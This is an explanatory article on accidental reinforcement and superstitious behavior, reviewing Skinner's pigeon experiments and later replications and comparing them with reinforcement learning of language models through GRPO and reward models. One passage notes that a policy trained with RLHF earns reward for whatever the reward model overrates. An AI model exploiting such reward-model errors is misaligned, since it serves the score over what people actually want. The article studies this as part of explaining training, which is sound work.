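# Accidental reinforcement and superstitious behavior in animal training and reward learning

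## How a reward can strengthen the wrong behavior

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behavior by a reward that follows it. For example, a hungry rat presses a lever, receives a food pellet, and from then on presses the lever more often. But a reward can also strengthen a behavior that did not produce it. If the pellet had dropped by chance while the rat was scratching its ear, the rat might have started scratching more often. Psychologists call this accidental (or "adventitious") reinforcement.

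The best-known account of accidental reinforcement is B. F. Skinner's 1948 article *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, which used it to explain the odd, repetitive movements of hungry pigeons fed at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Later experimenters disputed this explanation. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviewed their work and concluded that much so-called superstitious behavior is probably either typical of the species or a reaction to events that come before the reward. The term "superstitious behavior" is therefore best used for any behavior that persists although it has no effect on the reward, with accidental reinforcement as one possible cause.

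*The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in psychology, "reinforcement learning" refers to a family of mathematical models of how animals and humans learn. In machine learning, it is a way of training a program. The program tries things, a scoring rule returns a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring choices more likely. A program may develop a useless habit because it happened to be doing the useless thing when it received a reward, or because the scoring rule actually rewarded the useless thing. Any comparison between pigeons and programs has to distinguish these two causes.

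### Closeness in time and real dependence

Skinner's 1953 textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) defines a reward by its effect. To find out whether an event is a reward for a given animal, an experimenter counts how often the animal does something, makes the event follow it, and counts again. If the behavior has become more frequent, the event was a reward. An engineer's reward is instead a number, which strengthens a behavior only because the training procedure uses it to change the program.

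Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, count closeness in time and contingency among the properties that researchers widely agree are important for learning. Closeness in time means that the reward follows soon after the behavior. Contingency means that the reward depends on the behavior, coming reliably when the animal does it and not coming when it doesn't. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026), a hypothesis paper on teaching methods for autistic learners, expresses contingency as the probability of reward after the response minus the probability of reward without it. If food follows nine in ten lever presses and also arrives in two in ten comparable moments without a press, the contingency is 0.7. If food instead arrives in nine in ten of the moments without a press, a rat that presses still gets food as often and as promptly as before, but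 the contingency is zero and pressing no longer makes food more likely.

A clock or a random process delivers a response-independent reward, so nothing the learner does makes it more or less likely. But the learner will always be doing something around the time it arrives.

Skinner used the word "contingent" more loosely. To call a reward contingent on a response, he wrote in 1948, "may mean nothing more than that it follows the response". He thought that learning depended only on the order and proximity of the two events. On that view, an animal cannot tell from a single occasion whether its response caused the reward or merely came before it. An animal that kept track of many occasions could in principle do better, but only experiments can show how far real animals do so.

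Extinction is the opposite of conditioning. When the reward stops coming, the behavior becomes rarer. In the textbook on the B. F. Skinner Foundation site, Skinner writes that one reward can substantially increase a response, sometimes in a single abrupt step, while extinction may take many hours. A pigeon that was rewarded only occasionally may respond as many as 10,000 times after the rewards end before it more or less stops.

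Skinner's account of superstition depends on this imbalance. When a clock delivers food regardless of what the animal does, the food will sometimes arrive just after a particular movement and often will not. The movement can survive only if the rare coincidences strengthen it more than the unrewarded repetitions weaken it. Skinner therefore expected accidental reinforcement to work best when rewards come close together. A long gap leaves room for more unrewarded repetitions, and the animal's behavior becomes more varied as time passes, so the next reward is less likely to follow the same movement.

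### How a program learns from a score

A program trained by reinforcement has a policy, meaning its current probabilities of taking each action in each situation. Some randomness is useful, because a program that always did the same thing would never discover anything better. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes a common family of training methods called policy gradient. The program plays through a whole episode, such as one game, choosing its actions at random according to the policy. The training procedure then adds up the episode's rewards and makes the actions of a high-scoring episode more probable. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the same total scales the change for every action in the episode, including the mistakes.

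Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions a reward should strengthen. One old approach is the eligibility trace, a mark left by each action that fades with every step. In the version Cesarano uses, the credit for an action shrinks by a constant factor for each step between it and the reward. With a factor of 0.8, an action one step before the reward keeps 80 percent of the credit, and an action ten steps before it keeps about 11 percent. The credit depends only on how recent an action is, not on whether it caused the reward. If the decisive action came ten steps before the reward and a pointless one came last, the pointless one gets about seven times as much credit.

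The problem is acute in language models. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and its policy is the set of probabilities for the next token given the text so far. Developers often train it with an outcome reward, which scores the whole answer but not the individual steps. In mathematics, a checker can compare the final answer with a known solution and return 1 or 0. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that such a reward is extremely sparse, arrives only at the end of a long text, and does not distinguish between the intermediate tokens.

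A popular method for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, for example eight, and the checker scores them. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how much a single update rewards a change in any token's probability. If two of the eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers get the same score, their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. Every token receives the whole answer's advantage, so a mistake in the second line of a solution that ends correctly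 gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem.

No checker exists for most requests, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses a reward model instead. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the policy's answers in place of people, and it can score far more answers than people could read. But the policy also earns reward for whatever the reward model overrates, whether or not a person would have liked it.

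### Free, late and misspecified rewards

A reward can strengthen the wrong behavior because it does not depend on behavior at all. The standard example is a feeder that delivers food on a timer, whatever the animal does. The equivalent for a language model is a coin flip that decides the score of each answer. Chen and colleagues prove that under such a score, an answer's advantage in GRPO is zero on average. If a habit still grows stronger in one learner, coincidence is the natural explanation, although the training method itself may favor some behaviors.

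In other cases the learner does earn the reward, but the reward comes late or covers a whole episode. It then also reinforces incidental behavior, which is whatever else the learner happened to be doing when or before the reward came. In one laboratory task, a rat has two levers, only one of which delivers food. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* notes that the rat finds it harder to tell the working lever from the idle one when the food is delayed, since it has had time to do other things in between. An outcome reward has a similar effect on a language model even without a delay, because it reinforces a stock phrase in a correct solution as much as the algebra.

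A reward can also regularly reinforce behavior that nobody wanted. The designers may have written the wrong rule, which makes the reward misspecified, or they may have misapplied a sound rule, for example through a software fault that sends the points to the wrong place. A dog owner who hands over a biscuit to quiet a barking dog is rewarding the barking. Whatever the owner intended, the dog learns to bark because barking brings biscuits and silence does not.

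Skinner's idea of accidental reinforcement fits free rewards. It also fits late or blanket rewards when they strengthen incidental behavior, such as the stock phrase, which did not make the solution correct. If the phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, the chance of reward is the same with or without it, so its contingency is zero, like that of a pigeon's turn when food arrives on a timer. The idea does not fit the barking dog. Barking earns biscuits, so its contingency is positive and the reinforcement is not accidental. The barking is therefore not superstitious, though the owner may regret it.

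*Rate or Fate?* (2026) mathematically analyzes GRPO training with a checker that makes mistakes. Its central quantity, J, is the chance that a right answer is rewarded minus the chance that a wrong one is, so it measures the contingency between correctness and reward. If a checker passes 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.5, and according to the analysis training still ends up where a perfect checker would have led it, in roughly twice as many steps. If a checker passes 40 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, J is −0.2, and training moves steadily toward wrong answers. When J is 0, training has no average direction, and the policy changes only by chance.

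### A small model of drift

Chance alone can strengthen a behavior considerably, as a simple learner shows. On each trial it does A with probability p and something else otherwise, and it is rewarded every time. After A, the reward raises p to p + a(1 − p). After anything else, the reward strengthens that other behavior and p falls to p(1 − a). Here a, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single reward changes p. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* traces this rule to learning models published in the 1950s by Estes and, separately, by Bush and Mosteller. In those models, the new probabilities are a weighted average of the old ones and a vector that assigns 1 to the act just chosen and 0 to all others.

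With a = 0.2, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 moves to 0.6 if it does A and to 0.4 if it does not. From 0.6 it is likelier to do A again, which would take it to 0.68. This is Skinner's feedback loop in miniature: a reward makes the behavior more frequent, and a more frequent behavior is more likely to be in progress when the next reward comes. The average of p over many learners nevertheless stays where it was. The two possible results, each weighted by its probability, are

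p × [p + a(1 − p)] + (1 − p) × p(1 − a) = p² + p(1 − p) = p,

because the two terms that contain a cancel. The learner is pulled upward often and gently when p is high, and downward seldom but hard.

Each learner drifts toward always doing A or never doing it, even though the average p across learners stays constant. The quantity p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The same kind of algebra shows that each trial multiplies its expected value by 1 − a², or 0.96 when a = 0.2, so it halves about every 17 trials and approaches zero. Since every learner ends at 0 or 1 and the average is still the starting p, the fraction ending at 1 must equal the starting p.

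The same rule holds for more than two behaviors, because each behavior can be treated as one option and all the others combined as the second. If 100 learners start with three behaviors at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, about 60 will settle on the first, 30 on the second and 10 on the third, even though the reward never depends on what they do. An observer who saw only their final, fixed habits might suppose that each learner had found out what works, including the ten or so whose habit was rare at the start.

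A learner drifts more when a single event changes it more. The standard deviation of a single update is a√(p(1 − p)), or 0.1 for a = 0.2 and p = 0.5. If the learner instead averages the results of 100 trials before each update, the standard deviation falls to 0.01. The drift continues, but p(1 − p) now takes about 1,700 updates, or 170,000 trials, to halve. *Rate or Fate?* likewise shows that fluctuations in GRPO shrink with the square root of the number of answers in the group, and compares them to genetic drift in a small population.

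In his 1953 textbook, Skinner wrote that superstition would be unlikely if an animal always needed three rewards before it changed its behavior. Animals are vulnerable to coincidence because they have become able to learn from a single event. As in the formula, the faster an animal learns, the more easily a coincidence can change its behavior.

The model also shows why it matters whether a useless behavior actually earns its reward. If unrewarded trials leave p unchanged, and reward follows every A but only 80 percent of the alternatives, the average change in p per trial is a × p(1 − p) × 0.2, where 0.2 is the contingency, the difference between the two reward rates. At p = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the average change is 0.01, while the random steps are about 0.09. About a quarter of learners that start at 0.5 therefore still settle on the behavior that is rewarded less often. With 100 trials averaged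 into each update, practically none do. Averaging thus works well against accidental reinforcement, but it does not correct a misspecified reward. If A is the behavior that the designers did not want, averaging over more trials makes the learner more likely to settle on it.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) proved related results for REINFORCE and GRPO, two methods used to train language models. They studied a policy that chooses among several equally good actions and one bad one. With small enough steps, both methods reduce the bad action's probability to zero and end with all the probability on just one of the good actions. A standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If REINFORCE settles under this penalty, the good actions keep their original probabilities relative to one another. The theorem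 does not give the odds that the drift model does. GRPO also works differently from that model, because it compares answers within a group, so a reward that came on every trial would not change the policy.

The winner among equally good actions need not be a matter of luck either. *Rate or Fate?* models GRPO as a smooth flow without sampling noise. In that model, a correct method's share of the correct answers grows if it exceeds the sum of the squared shares of all the correct methods. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that sum is 0.46, so as long as some answers are still wrong, the most common method grows and the other two shrink in every run. Under the drift model, one of those two would have won in 40 learners out of 100. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the resulting loss of variety as a recognized problem of reinforcement learning in language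 models. When a trained model always solves a problem the same way, the habit may be an accident of sampling or an amplified version of a tendency the model already had.

The drift model illustrates the process but is not fitted to animal data. Its largest omission is extinction. Every trial in the model brings a reward, whereas a pigeon fed on a timer repeats its movement many times without getting food. This omission affects where learning ends as well as how fast it proceeds. *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (2015) contrasts rules of this type, which change probabilities only after a reward and have end states that a learner cannot leave, with rules that also lower an action's probability after a failure. Rules of the second type have no such end states, so a learner can lose a habit and pick up another.

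The model also doesn't account for what the learner expects. In Cesarano's equations, the gap between the reward received and the reward expected strengthens a response. Free rewards raise the value that the learner attaches to the whole situation, so the gap shrinks, and a fully expected reward strengthens nothing. If an animal learned this way, the first few free meals might create a habit, but the hundredth might barely strengthen it.

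Even the drift to "always" or "never" depends on the learning rule. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes a law of effect under which a learner chooses each behavior in proportion to the total reward it has brought so far. Each new reward is then a smaller part of a growing total, so early accidents bias the learner but don't commit it to one behavior. If behaviors A and B start with one unit of credit each, and every trial adds one unit to the chosen behavior, the learner's final share of A is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. According to the survey, learning models of this general sort have had mixed results, and a model that fits one experiment often fails to generalize to others.

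## Skinner's pigeons and the experiments that repeated his

In his 1948 experiment, Skinner kept eight pigeons hungry, at 75 percent of their well-fed weight, and put each of them in a cage for a few minutes a day. At regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, a clock moved a food hopper within reach for five seconds. Nothing a bird did could bring the food sooner or keep it away.

Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body from side to side, and one made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been prominent before the regular meals began. The other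 two birds developed no clear movement.

Skinner explained the rituals by the feedback loop described earlier, in which each chance meal makes a movement more frequent and therefore more likely to coincide with the next meal. Most of the birds eventually repeated their movement five or six times in 15 seconds. At that rate, a meal delivered at any moment comes within about three seconds of the last repetition, so coincidences are no longer rare. It is harder to explain how the movement first became so frequent.

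Skinner favored short intervals between feedings partly because a pigeon's behavior quickly becomes more varied after a meal. He imagined taking 100 photographs of a pigeon, each two seconds after the hopper had swung away. Nearly all of them would show the bird close to the hopper, facing the wall or just turning aside. If the photographs were taken after ten seconds instead, they would show the bird all over the cage. In his experiments, an interval of 15 seconds worked very well and one of a minute much less well, although an established ritual could persist at longer intervals. One bird kept responding at a high rate when he lengthened the interval to two minutes.

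Skinner followed another bird for many hours, feeding it once a minute. Its ritual began as a sharp movement of the head to the left, which grew more energetic until the body turned too and the bird added a step or two. Eventually the bird mainly hopped from its right foot to its left. Skinner recorded the steps by standing the bird on a drum-like device that closed an electrical contact at each one. These were the only measurements in the article. The bird paused for 10 to 20 seconds after each meal and then hopped rapidly until the next one. After he switched off the clock, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less stopped.

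He then restarted the clock, and the hop came back. When he extinguished it again and restarted the clock a second time, the bird began walking about the cage, and the hop never returned. The second restart looks like good evidence for accidental reinforcement, since the same bird in the same cage acquired a new ritual. The first restart fits that explanation less well. The bird had hardly hopped for 20 minutes when the food returned, so the first meals probably followed some other movement. Yet hopping increased slightly after the first meal and more after the second. Food seems to have revived the hop without having to coincide with it first.

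Skinner compared the pigeons to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists an arm after releasing the ball. He conceded that his feeding schedule somewhat favored whatever pigeons tend to do 15 seconds after a meal. But he thought the variety of rituals showed that the form of the behavior was not fixed in advance.

Later experimenters disputed this claim of variety, and Skinner's article contains little evidence to defend it. In the encyclopedia entry *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, Steele (2019) notes that Skinner did not report how many sessions he ran, how he identified the responses or how close in time each one came to the food. The timing matters most, because if a bird turns in circles just after eating and then does something else until the next meal, the food follows the later behavior rather than the turning.

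### What the birds were doing when the food came

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what each bird did in every second between meals. Earlier findings had given them reasons to doubt that accidental reinforcement explained the birds' behavior. Rats that receive food at intervals drink far more water than they need, mostly just after eating. Food does not closely follow the drinking, so accidental reinforcement is a poor explanation for it. Brown and Jenkins had also found that if a disk on the wall lights up for a few seconds before each free meal, a hungry pigeon will start to peck it, usually within a hundred meals. Williams and Williams then showed that pigeons keep pecking the disk even when a peck turns off the light and cancels the meal.

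Four White Carneau pigeons, two of which had been in earlier experiments, received food regardless of what they did. In one phase the food came every 12 seconds. In another it came at irregular intervals of 3 to 21 seconds, averaging about 8. The food stayed within reach for two seconds each time, and a daily session ended after 64 deliveries. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behavior. For comparison, two more pigeons received food only when they pecked a lighted key.

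After enough sessions, the time between meals had two parts. Soon after eating, the birds pecked the floor, made quarter turns, flapped their wings, stepped along the wall that held the feeder or stretched their beaks to the ceiling. Staddon and Simmelhag called these "interim activities". Later in the interval, each bird changed to a "terminal response" and kept it up until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, this usually began six to eight seconds after the last meal. The interim activities differed a good deal from bird to bird, but all four birds on this schedule had the same terminal response, pecking at the feeder wall. A bird might skip one of its usual activities, but it did not perform them out of order.

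The terminal response also varied with the likelihood of food. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited more than 13 seconds would get no food until the 21st second. Two birds pecked a little less during that gap, and one of them briefly went back to turning.

The distinction between terminal responses, which occur just before food arrives, and interim activities, which occur earlier in the wait, makes Skinner's descriptions harder to interpret. His hopping bird was evidently showing a terminal response, because it kept hopping until the food arrived. But Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of the other rituals he described were interim activities. These can be much more striking, especially early in training, when their own birds jumped in the air or made odd movements of the head and limbs. Food seldom came directly after interim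 activities, so it could hardly have strengthened them in the way Skinner proposed.

The early sessions are the most relevant to his explanation. In three of the four birds, the most common behavior at first was holding the head in the feeder opening, which was also the behavior most often in progress when food arrived. Bird 49 did almost nothing else at first, and according to Steele it spent more than 90 percent of the last two seconds before each meal doing this. Between its seventh and eighth sessions, it abruptly switched to pecking the wall, which it had not done in any earlier session. The table shows when each bird first pecked, with the numbers of meals calculated from the 64 meals in each session.

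| Bird | Experience | First free-food schedule | First session with wall pecking | Free meals before that session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Veteran | Every 12 seconds | 1st | 0 |
| 49 | New | Every 12 seconds | 8th | about 450 |
| 47 | New | Irregular | 28th | about 1,700 |
| 29 | Veteran | Irregular | 38th, after a change to every 12 seconds | about 2,400 |

Steele writes that the other five pigeons changed similarly, but the 1971 article describes free feeding in only four birds and reports that the head-in-feeder posture dominated early in three.

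If food strengthens whatever it follows, the head-in-feeder posture should have become permanent. It was frequent and often followed by food, and it let the bird eat for the full two seconds. In the drift model described earlier, a behavior this dominant would almost never be replaced. Pecking had no such history in Bird 49. To explain the switch by accidental reinforcement, one would have to suppose that a single stray peck just before a meal in the eighth session outweighed several hundred coincidences favoring the old posture, and that something similar happened in other birds, always in favor of pecking. The evidence comes from few animals, and one of the two experimenters did all the scoring, but the change was too large to depend on fine judgments.

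Staddon and Simmelhag found a better explanation in Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal comes to react to a signal for food much as it reacts to the food. Here the signal is the time since the last meal. Because grain makes pigeons peck, they also peck when it is due. Psychologists call this stimulus substitution, because the signal takes the place of the food.

They did not think it explained everything. Bird 29 kept its head in the feeder as a terminal response throughout the irregular schedule, and began pecking only some time after the schedule changed. Skinner and others had seen lasting rituals that did not involve pecking. It was also unclear why a bird that expected grain would peck the wall instead of the feeder. Rachlin had used a lighted key to signal a reduction in electric shock, and his pigeons pecked the key even though shock is not known to make pigeons peck.

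Staddon and Simmelhag therefore proposed a broader scheme, modeled on natural selection. An animal's species, past and present needs determine which behaviors it brings to a situation, and reinforcement then eliminates some of them. On this view, reinforcement does not have to create the terminal response out of random movements. Steele explains that the scheme also covers the interim activities, because another meal is unlikely just after the last one, and evolution may have favored animals that used such moments to attend to other needs, such as water.

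### Why other pigeons did not peck

In 1985 William Timberlake and Gary Lucas, psychologists at Indiana University, where Skinner was working when he published his article, reported nine further experiments in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*. They began with four female White Carneau pigeons and Skinner's timing, five seconds of food every 15 seconds. They used a roomy box, about 80 by 76 centimeters, and recorded each bird's behavior every three seconds.

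All four birds soon behaved in almost the same way. When the hopper dropped, they often circled away from it, then returned to the feeder wall. There they bobbed their heads, swung their necks, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched it with their feet until the next meal. One bird often stood nearly still beside the feeder instead. The "wall-directed behavior" was already common in the first two sessions, which included only 80 meals. None of the birds pecked the wall.

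The birds did differ individually, with some scratching or swinging their necks more than others. Timberlake and Lucas recognized most of Skinner's rituals in their own birds, but as parts of a shared pattern. A pendulum movement and a side-to-side step, for example, could be two versions of the same activity. They suggested that Skinner had noticed different movements in different birds because he used no fixed categories and counted any movement that became more frequent, no matter when it occurred between meals. He may also have watched mostly in early sessions, when behavior might have been more varied, though they had no strong evidence for this greater variety. The common direction of the movements would also have been harder to see in a small cage or one with the hopper in a corner.

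| | Skinner | Staddon and Simmelhag | Timberlake and Lucas, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on free food | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight, as a share of well-fed weight | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Time between meals | Usually 15 seconds | 12 seconds, or 3 to 21 | 15 seconds |
| Access to food | 5 seconds | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Free-food sessions | Not stated | 72 to 137 | 20 |
| Method of recording | Description, with a step counter for one bird | Buttons for 16 kinds of behavior | One category every 3 seconds |
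| Behavior before food | Different in each bird | Pecking at the feeder wall | Stepping, bobbing and bumping at the feeder wall |

The absence of pecking was a problem for stimulus substitution, so Timberlake and Lucas tried to produce it. They cut access to food to two seconds, since a shorter meal might keep a bird closer to the feeder, but this made no difference. They then tried four White King pigeons, a breed in which another researcher had seen more pecking. One pecked persistently, and it pecked more when they shortened the interval between feedings from 15 seconds to 9. The other three only increased their other wall-directed behavior. Breed may affect how often pigeons peck, but it cannot explain the conflict with Staddon and Simmelhag, whose four free-food birds were White Carneaux, like Timberlake and Lucas's earlier birds.

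Long training had a clearer effect. Timberlake and Lucas gave four new White Carneaux pigeons 50 sessions of 40 meals each. One began to peck often around session 20 and another around session 45, or after roughly 800 and 1,800 meals. Both had first spent days bobbing their heads in a lower, more horizontal posture. Even after they began pecking often, they pecked in only about a fifth of the observations. In the 1971 experiment, two birds needed more than 1,700 meals before they pecked, so an experimenter who stopped after 20 short sessions would have missed the pecking. However, length of training does not explain why birds 31 and 49 started much sooner.

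The interval between meals probably contributes too, since Innis, Simmelhag-Grant and Staddon had found that pigeons almost never pecked when meals were more than 12 seconds apart. Scoring may also explain part of the disagreement, because some researchers had counted head bobs that never touched the wall as pecks. Still, Timberlake and Lucas had no doubt that other laboratories had seen real pecking. They thought these laboratories had also seen plenty of wall-directed behavior but had concentrated on the pecks. Staddon and Simmelhag, for example, had recorded pigeons stepping back and forth along the feeder wall and classed it as an interim activity.

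Sex may also be a factor, because the birds in the 1985 experiments were female. Fernandez and Timberlake compared male and female pigeons in 2020, and their results supported the disparity between the earlier reports. However, neither sex showed the unique rituals that Skinner had described.

### Rewarding the ritual and withholding food for it

Timberlake and Lucas reasoned that if occasional coincidences were keeping the birds at the feeder wall, rewarding them reliably for being there should keep them there more. With four experienced birds, they delivered food once a bird had stayed close to the feeder for three seconds, so a bird that never left could eat far more often than before. Three of the four spent a slightly smaller share of their time at the wall. They still walked away after each meal, and because meals came more often, the walks took up more of their time. In another condition,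 staying near the feeder could make a meal come sooner but could not earn extra meals, and time at the wall did not change consistently.

This result is less damaging to Skinner's account than it may seem, because wall-directed behavior usually continued until the food came. Food therefore already followed the behavior in most intervals, and a rule ensuring that it always did added little. Timberlake and Lucas considered this kind of ceiling effect for only one bird, and pointed out that the behavior could still have increased in the others.

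The results under the opposite rule are harder to reconcile with accidental reinforcement. Four new birds received a meal every 15 seconds only if they stayed away from the feeder, except during the first three seconds after the previous meal. All four still began to step, bump and bob along the feeder wall. They had received about 30 free meals while getting used to the hopper, so coincidences could have reinforced the behavior early on, but after that, staying near the feeder lost them food.

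The consequences of their behavior changed what three of the four birds did. One soon switched to standing almost still off to the side. Two others gradually spent less time at the wall and more time circling, or bobbing toward the middle of the box. The fourth carried on as before. The three that changed turned to other things that pigeons do when free food arrives regularly, rather than to arbitrary new movements.

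Staddon and Simmelhag had seen a similarly limited effect when they made food depend on pecking a key. The birds went through much the same sequence between meals whether or not they had to peck. The requirement seemed mainly to determine where they pecked, rather than how often or in what form.

Timberlake and Lucas also repeated Skinner's extinction test. They withheld food for 12 sessions, until four birds stood motionless nearly all the time, and then resumed timed feeding. The same wall-directed behavior returned. They took this as evidence against Skinner, who had reported a new ritual on retraining. But Skinner's bird had also gone back to its old hop when food resumed after the first extinction, and changed to walking only after the second. Timberlake and Lucas extinguished the behavior only once, so their result is consistent with his.

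### Three explanations for the rituals

If rituals arise by accidental reinforcement, different birds should acquire different ones, and a behavior that food often follows should last. The later experiments contradict both predictions, although the evidence against the first is less decisive than it looks. Most pigeons may tend to do the same thing when food is due, in which case coincidences would strengthen that behavior in most of them. In the drift model, too, the behavior that is most likely at the start is also the most likely to become the ritual. This explanation is compatible with Skinner's remark that his clock favored certain behaviors.

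Timberlake and Lucas had two answers to this defense. First, if accidents had gone on to shape a shared starting pattern, the birds should have grown less alike over time. Their impression was that the birds grew more alike, though they could not evaluate this precisely. Second, if chance meals strengthen the same behavior in nearly all pigeons, even against an explicit rule, then the species explains far more of the ritual than the accidents do. This second answer is persuasive, but Bird 49 is a more direct problem for the defense, because it gave up a behavior that food had followed hundreds of times.

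Skinner was not convinced. In an extract from his later book *Upon Further Reflection* on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's site, he replied that he was "quite sure" of the original observation, which he had repeated many times, often as a lecture demonstration. A hungry pigeon fed every 20 seconds, he wrote, would soon show "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody could predict its form. In another extract on the site, he calls the effect some of the best evidence for the power of operant conditioning, the process by which consequences change behavior. He suggests that Staddon and Simmelhag may have challenged it for that reason.

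Skinner's reply does not settle the dispute. One pigeon in a lecture hall can show that a ritual develops, but none of his critics denied that. To show that the ritual's form is unpredictable, he would have had to compare many birds using the same categories, and he gave no such comparison in the reply. Staddon later argued that Skinner had won readers over by inviting them to put themselves in the pigeon's place. The 1948 article does describe the bird as behaving "as if" its movements brought the food. A person who kept turning in circles before each meal might well believe that the turning helped, but that isn't evidence of why a pigeon turns.

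Stimulus substitution predicts, more narrowly, that a pigeon expecting grain will behave as it does toward grain. This explains why the 1971 birds pecked late in the interval and why their pecking rose and fell with the likelihood of food, but not why Timberlake and Lucas saw so little pecking. It also doesn't explain why pigeons peck a lighted disk within a hundred meals but take hundreds or thousands of meals to peck a wall when time is the only signal. Even the pecks that Timberlake and Lucas did see looked more like searching than eating. The birds struck glancing blows along the lower part of the wall and sometimes swept their beaks sideways across the floor, as pigeons do to uncover food. In films from another laboratory, pigeons pecked the wall with open beaks, hard enough to scatter grain.

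Timberlake and Lucas proposed that frequent food brings out a set of food-getting behaviors typical of the species, from searching to swallowing. The behaviors that appear depend on how soon food is due and what the surroundings offer. Circling away from an empty feeder is useless in a box, but it makes sense for a bird that eats scattered seed and moves on after a few pecks. Water in nature usually stays in one place, and pigeons that receive water on a timer do not circle away after drinking.

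If this is right, moving the food should change the ritual. Timberlake and Lucas tested four new birds with the hopper in the middle of the floor. Two of them walked around the center with their heads bobbing toward the floor, much as pigeons do when they forage on the ground. A third circled away from the feeder and then stepped and bobbed at a side wall, and the fourth mixed circling with bobbing at a wall. Moving the hopper changed the behavior, but two birds still directed much of theirs at walls without food.

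Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a test by Fernandez and Timberlake of whether individuals of other species also develop their own rituals when food arrives on a timer. Ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much like one another. Chickens on the same schedules did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, which is how their wild counterparts find food. Accidental reinforcement alone does not explain why chickens would scratch and pigeons would circle.

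The foraging account has the most trouble explaining the behavior that Timberlake and Lucas saw most. They could not say how stepping, bobbing and bumping against a wall helps a pigeon find seed. They noticed that young pigeons move similarly when begging for food, and that females make a few of the same movements when soliciting food from males during courtship. An explanation that can draw on searching, begging and courtship is difficult to refute just by watching pigeons. It also does not explain some differences between individual birds, including why Skinner's hopping pigeon started to walk.

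## What animals and people do when reward no longer depends on them

The better evidence for accidental reinforcement comes from behavior that was required to get food at first but later wasn't. In an experiment Neuringer published in 1970, pigeons received food for just three pecks at a key. They kept pecking after food began to arrive regardless of what they did.

FORRT's *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repetition of the experiment, by Gleeson and colleagues in 1989, and records it as successful. They too rewarded the first three pecks of inexperienced pigeons, and then delivered food at irregular times. In Neuringer's version, every peck had also set off a flash of light, which might have become rewarding in itself. Gleeson and colleagues left out the flash, and their pigeons still kept pecking.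 The free food rarely if ever arrived at the moment of a peck, so if coincidences kept the birds pecking, there was some delay between the peck and the food.

The drift model shows how three rewards could have such a lasting effect. With a = 0.2, three rewards raise the probability of a behavior from 0.05 to about 0.51. Free rewards would then make the behavior permanent in about half of all learners, compared with one in twenty if the rewards had been free from the start.

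Pecking is an awkward behavior to test, though, because pigeons peck at things that are paired with food even when pecking earns nothing. In Brown and Jenkins's experiment, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked a lighted disk, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026). Ingvarsson and Fernandez suspect that lights drew pecks the same way in Neuringer's experiment and similar ones. The 1989 replication weakens this objection but doesn't eliminate it, since a key may attract pecks even without a flash.

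### Trained habits under free food

Other experimenters trained pigeons for longer before making the food free. Ingvarsson and Fernandez write that in many of these experiments pecking declined, often to almost nothing. One research group fed pigeons at intervals of 5 to 240 seconds, first for pecking and then for free at the same intervals. Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude from the results that closeness in time between pecking and food cannot maintain pecking by itself.

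In the second of their nine experiments, Timberlake and Lucas gave accidental reinforcement a better chance of working by first training two inexperienced pigeons to peck the feeder wall and two to turn in circles. On the third and last day of training, each bird earned 40 meals, each for the first correct response after 15 seconds had passed. Starting the next day, food came every 15 seconds for 20 sessions, whatever the bird did. Because the timing stayed the same, the birds could not easily notice the change. The observer who scored their behavior did not know what each bird had learned.

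The trained behavior was frequent when the free food began, so food should often have followed it. The behavior still declined rapidly, and the usual stepping, bobbing and bumping along the feeder wall emerged. Pecking fell to zero or close to it. Some turning remained, and the birds trained to turn continued to move around more than the other two.

Timberlake and Lucas offered several reasons why pecking had lasted in earlier experiments. Those pigeons might have had far more training, or a lighted key might have been a better target than a wall. The experimenters might also have missed other behavior because their equipment counted only pecks. More training cannot explain Neuringer's result, since his birds had earned three meals and Timberlake and Lucas's had earned at least 40. The target is a more plausible reason, and so is the timing, because a bird can't anticipate irregular meals,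 like those in the 1989 replication, the way it can anticipate meals that come every 15 seconds.

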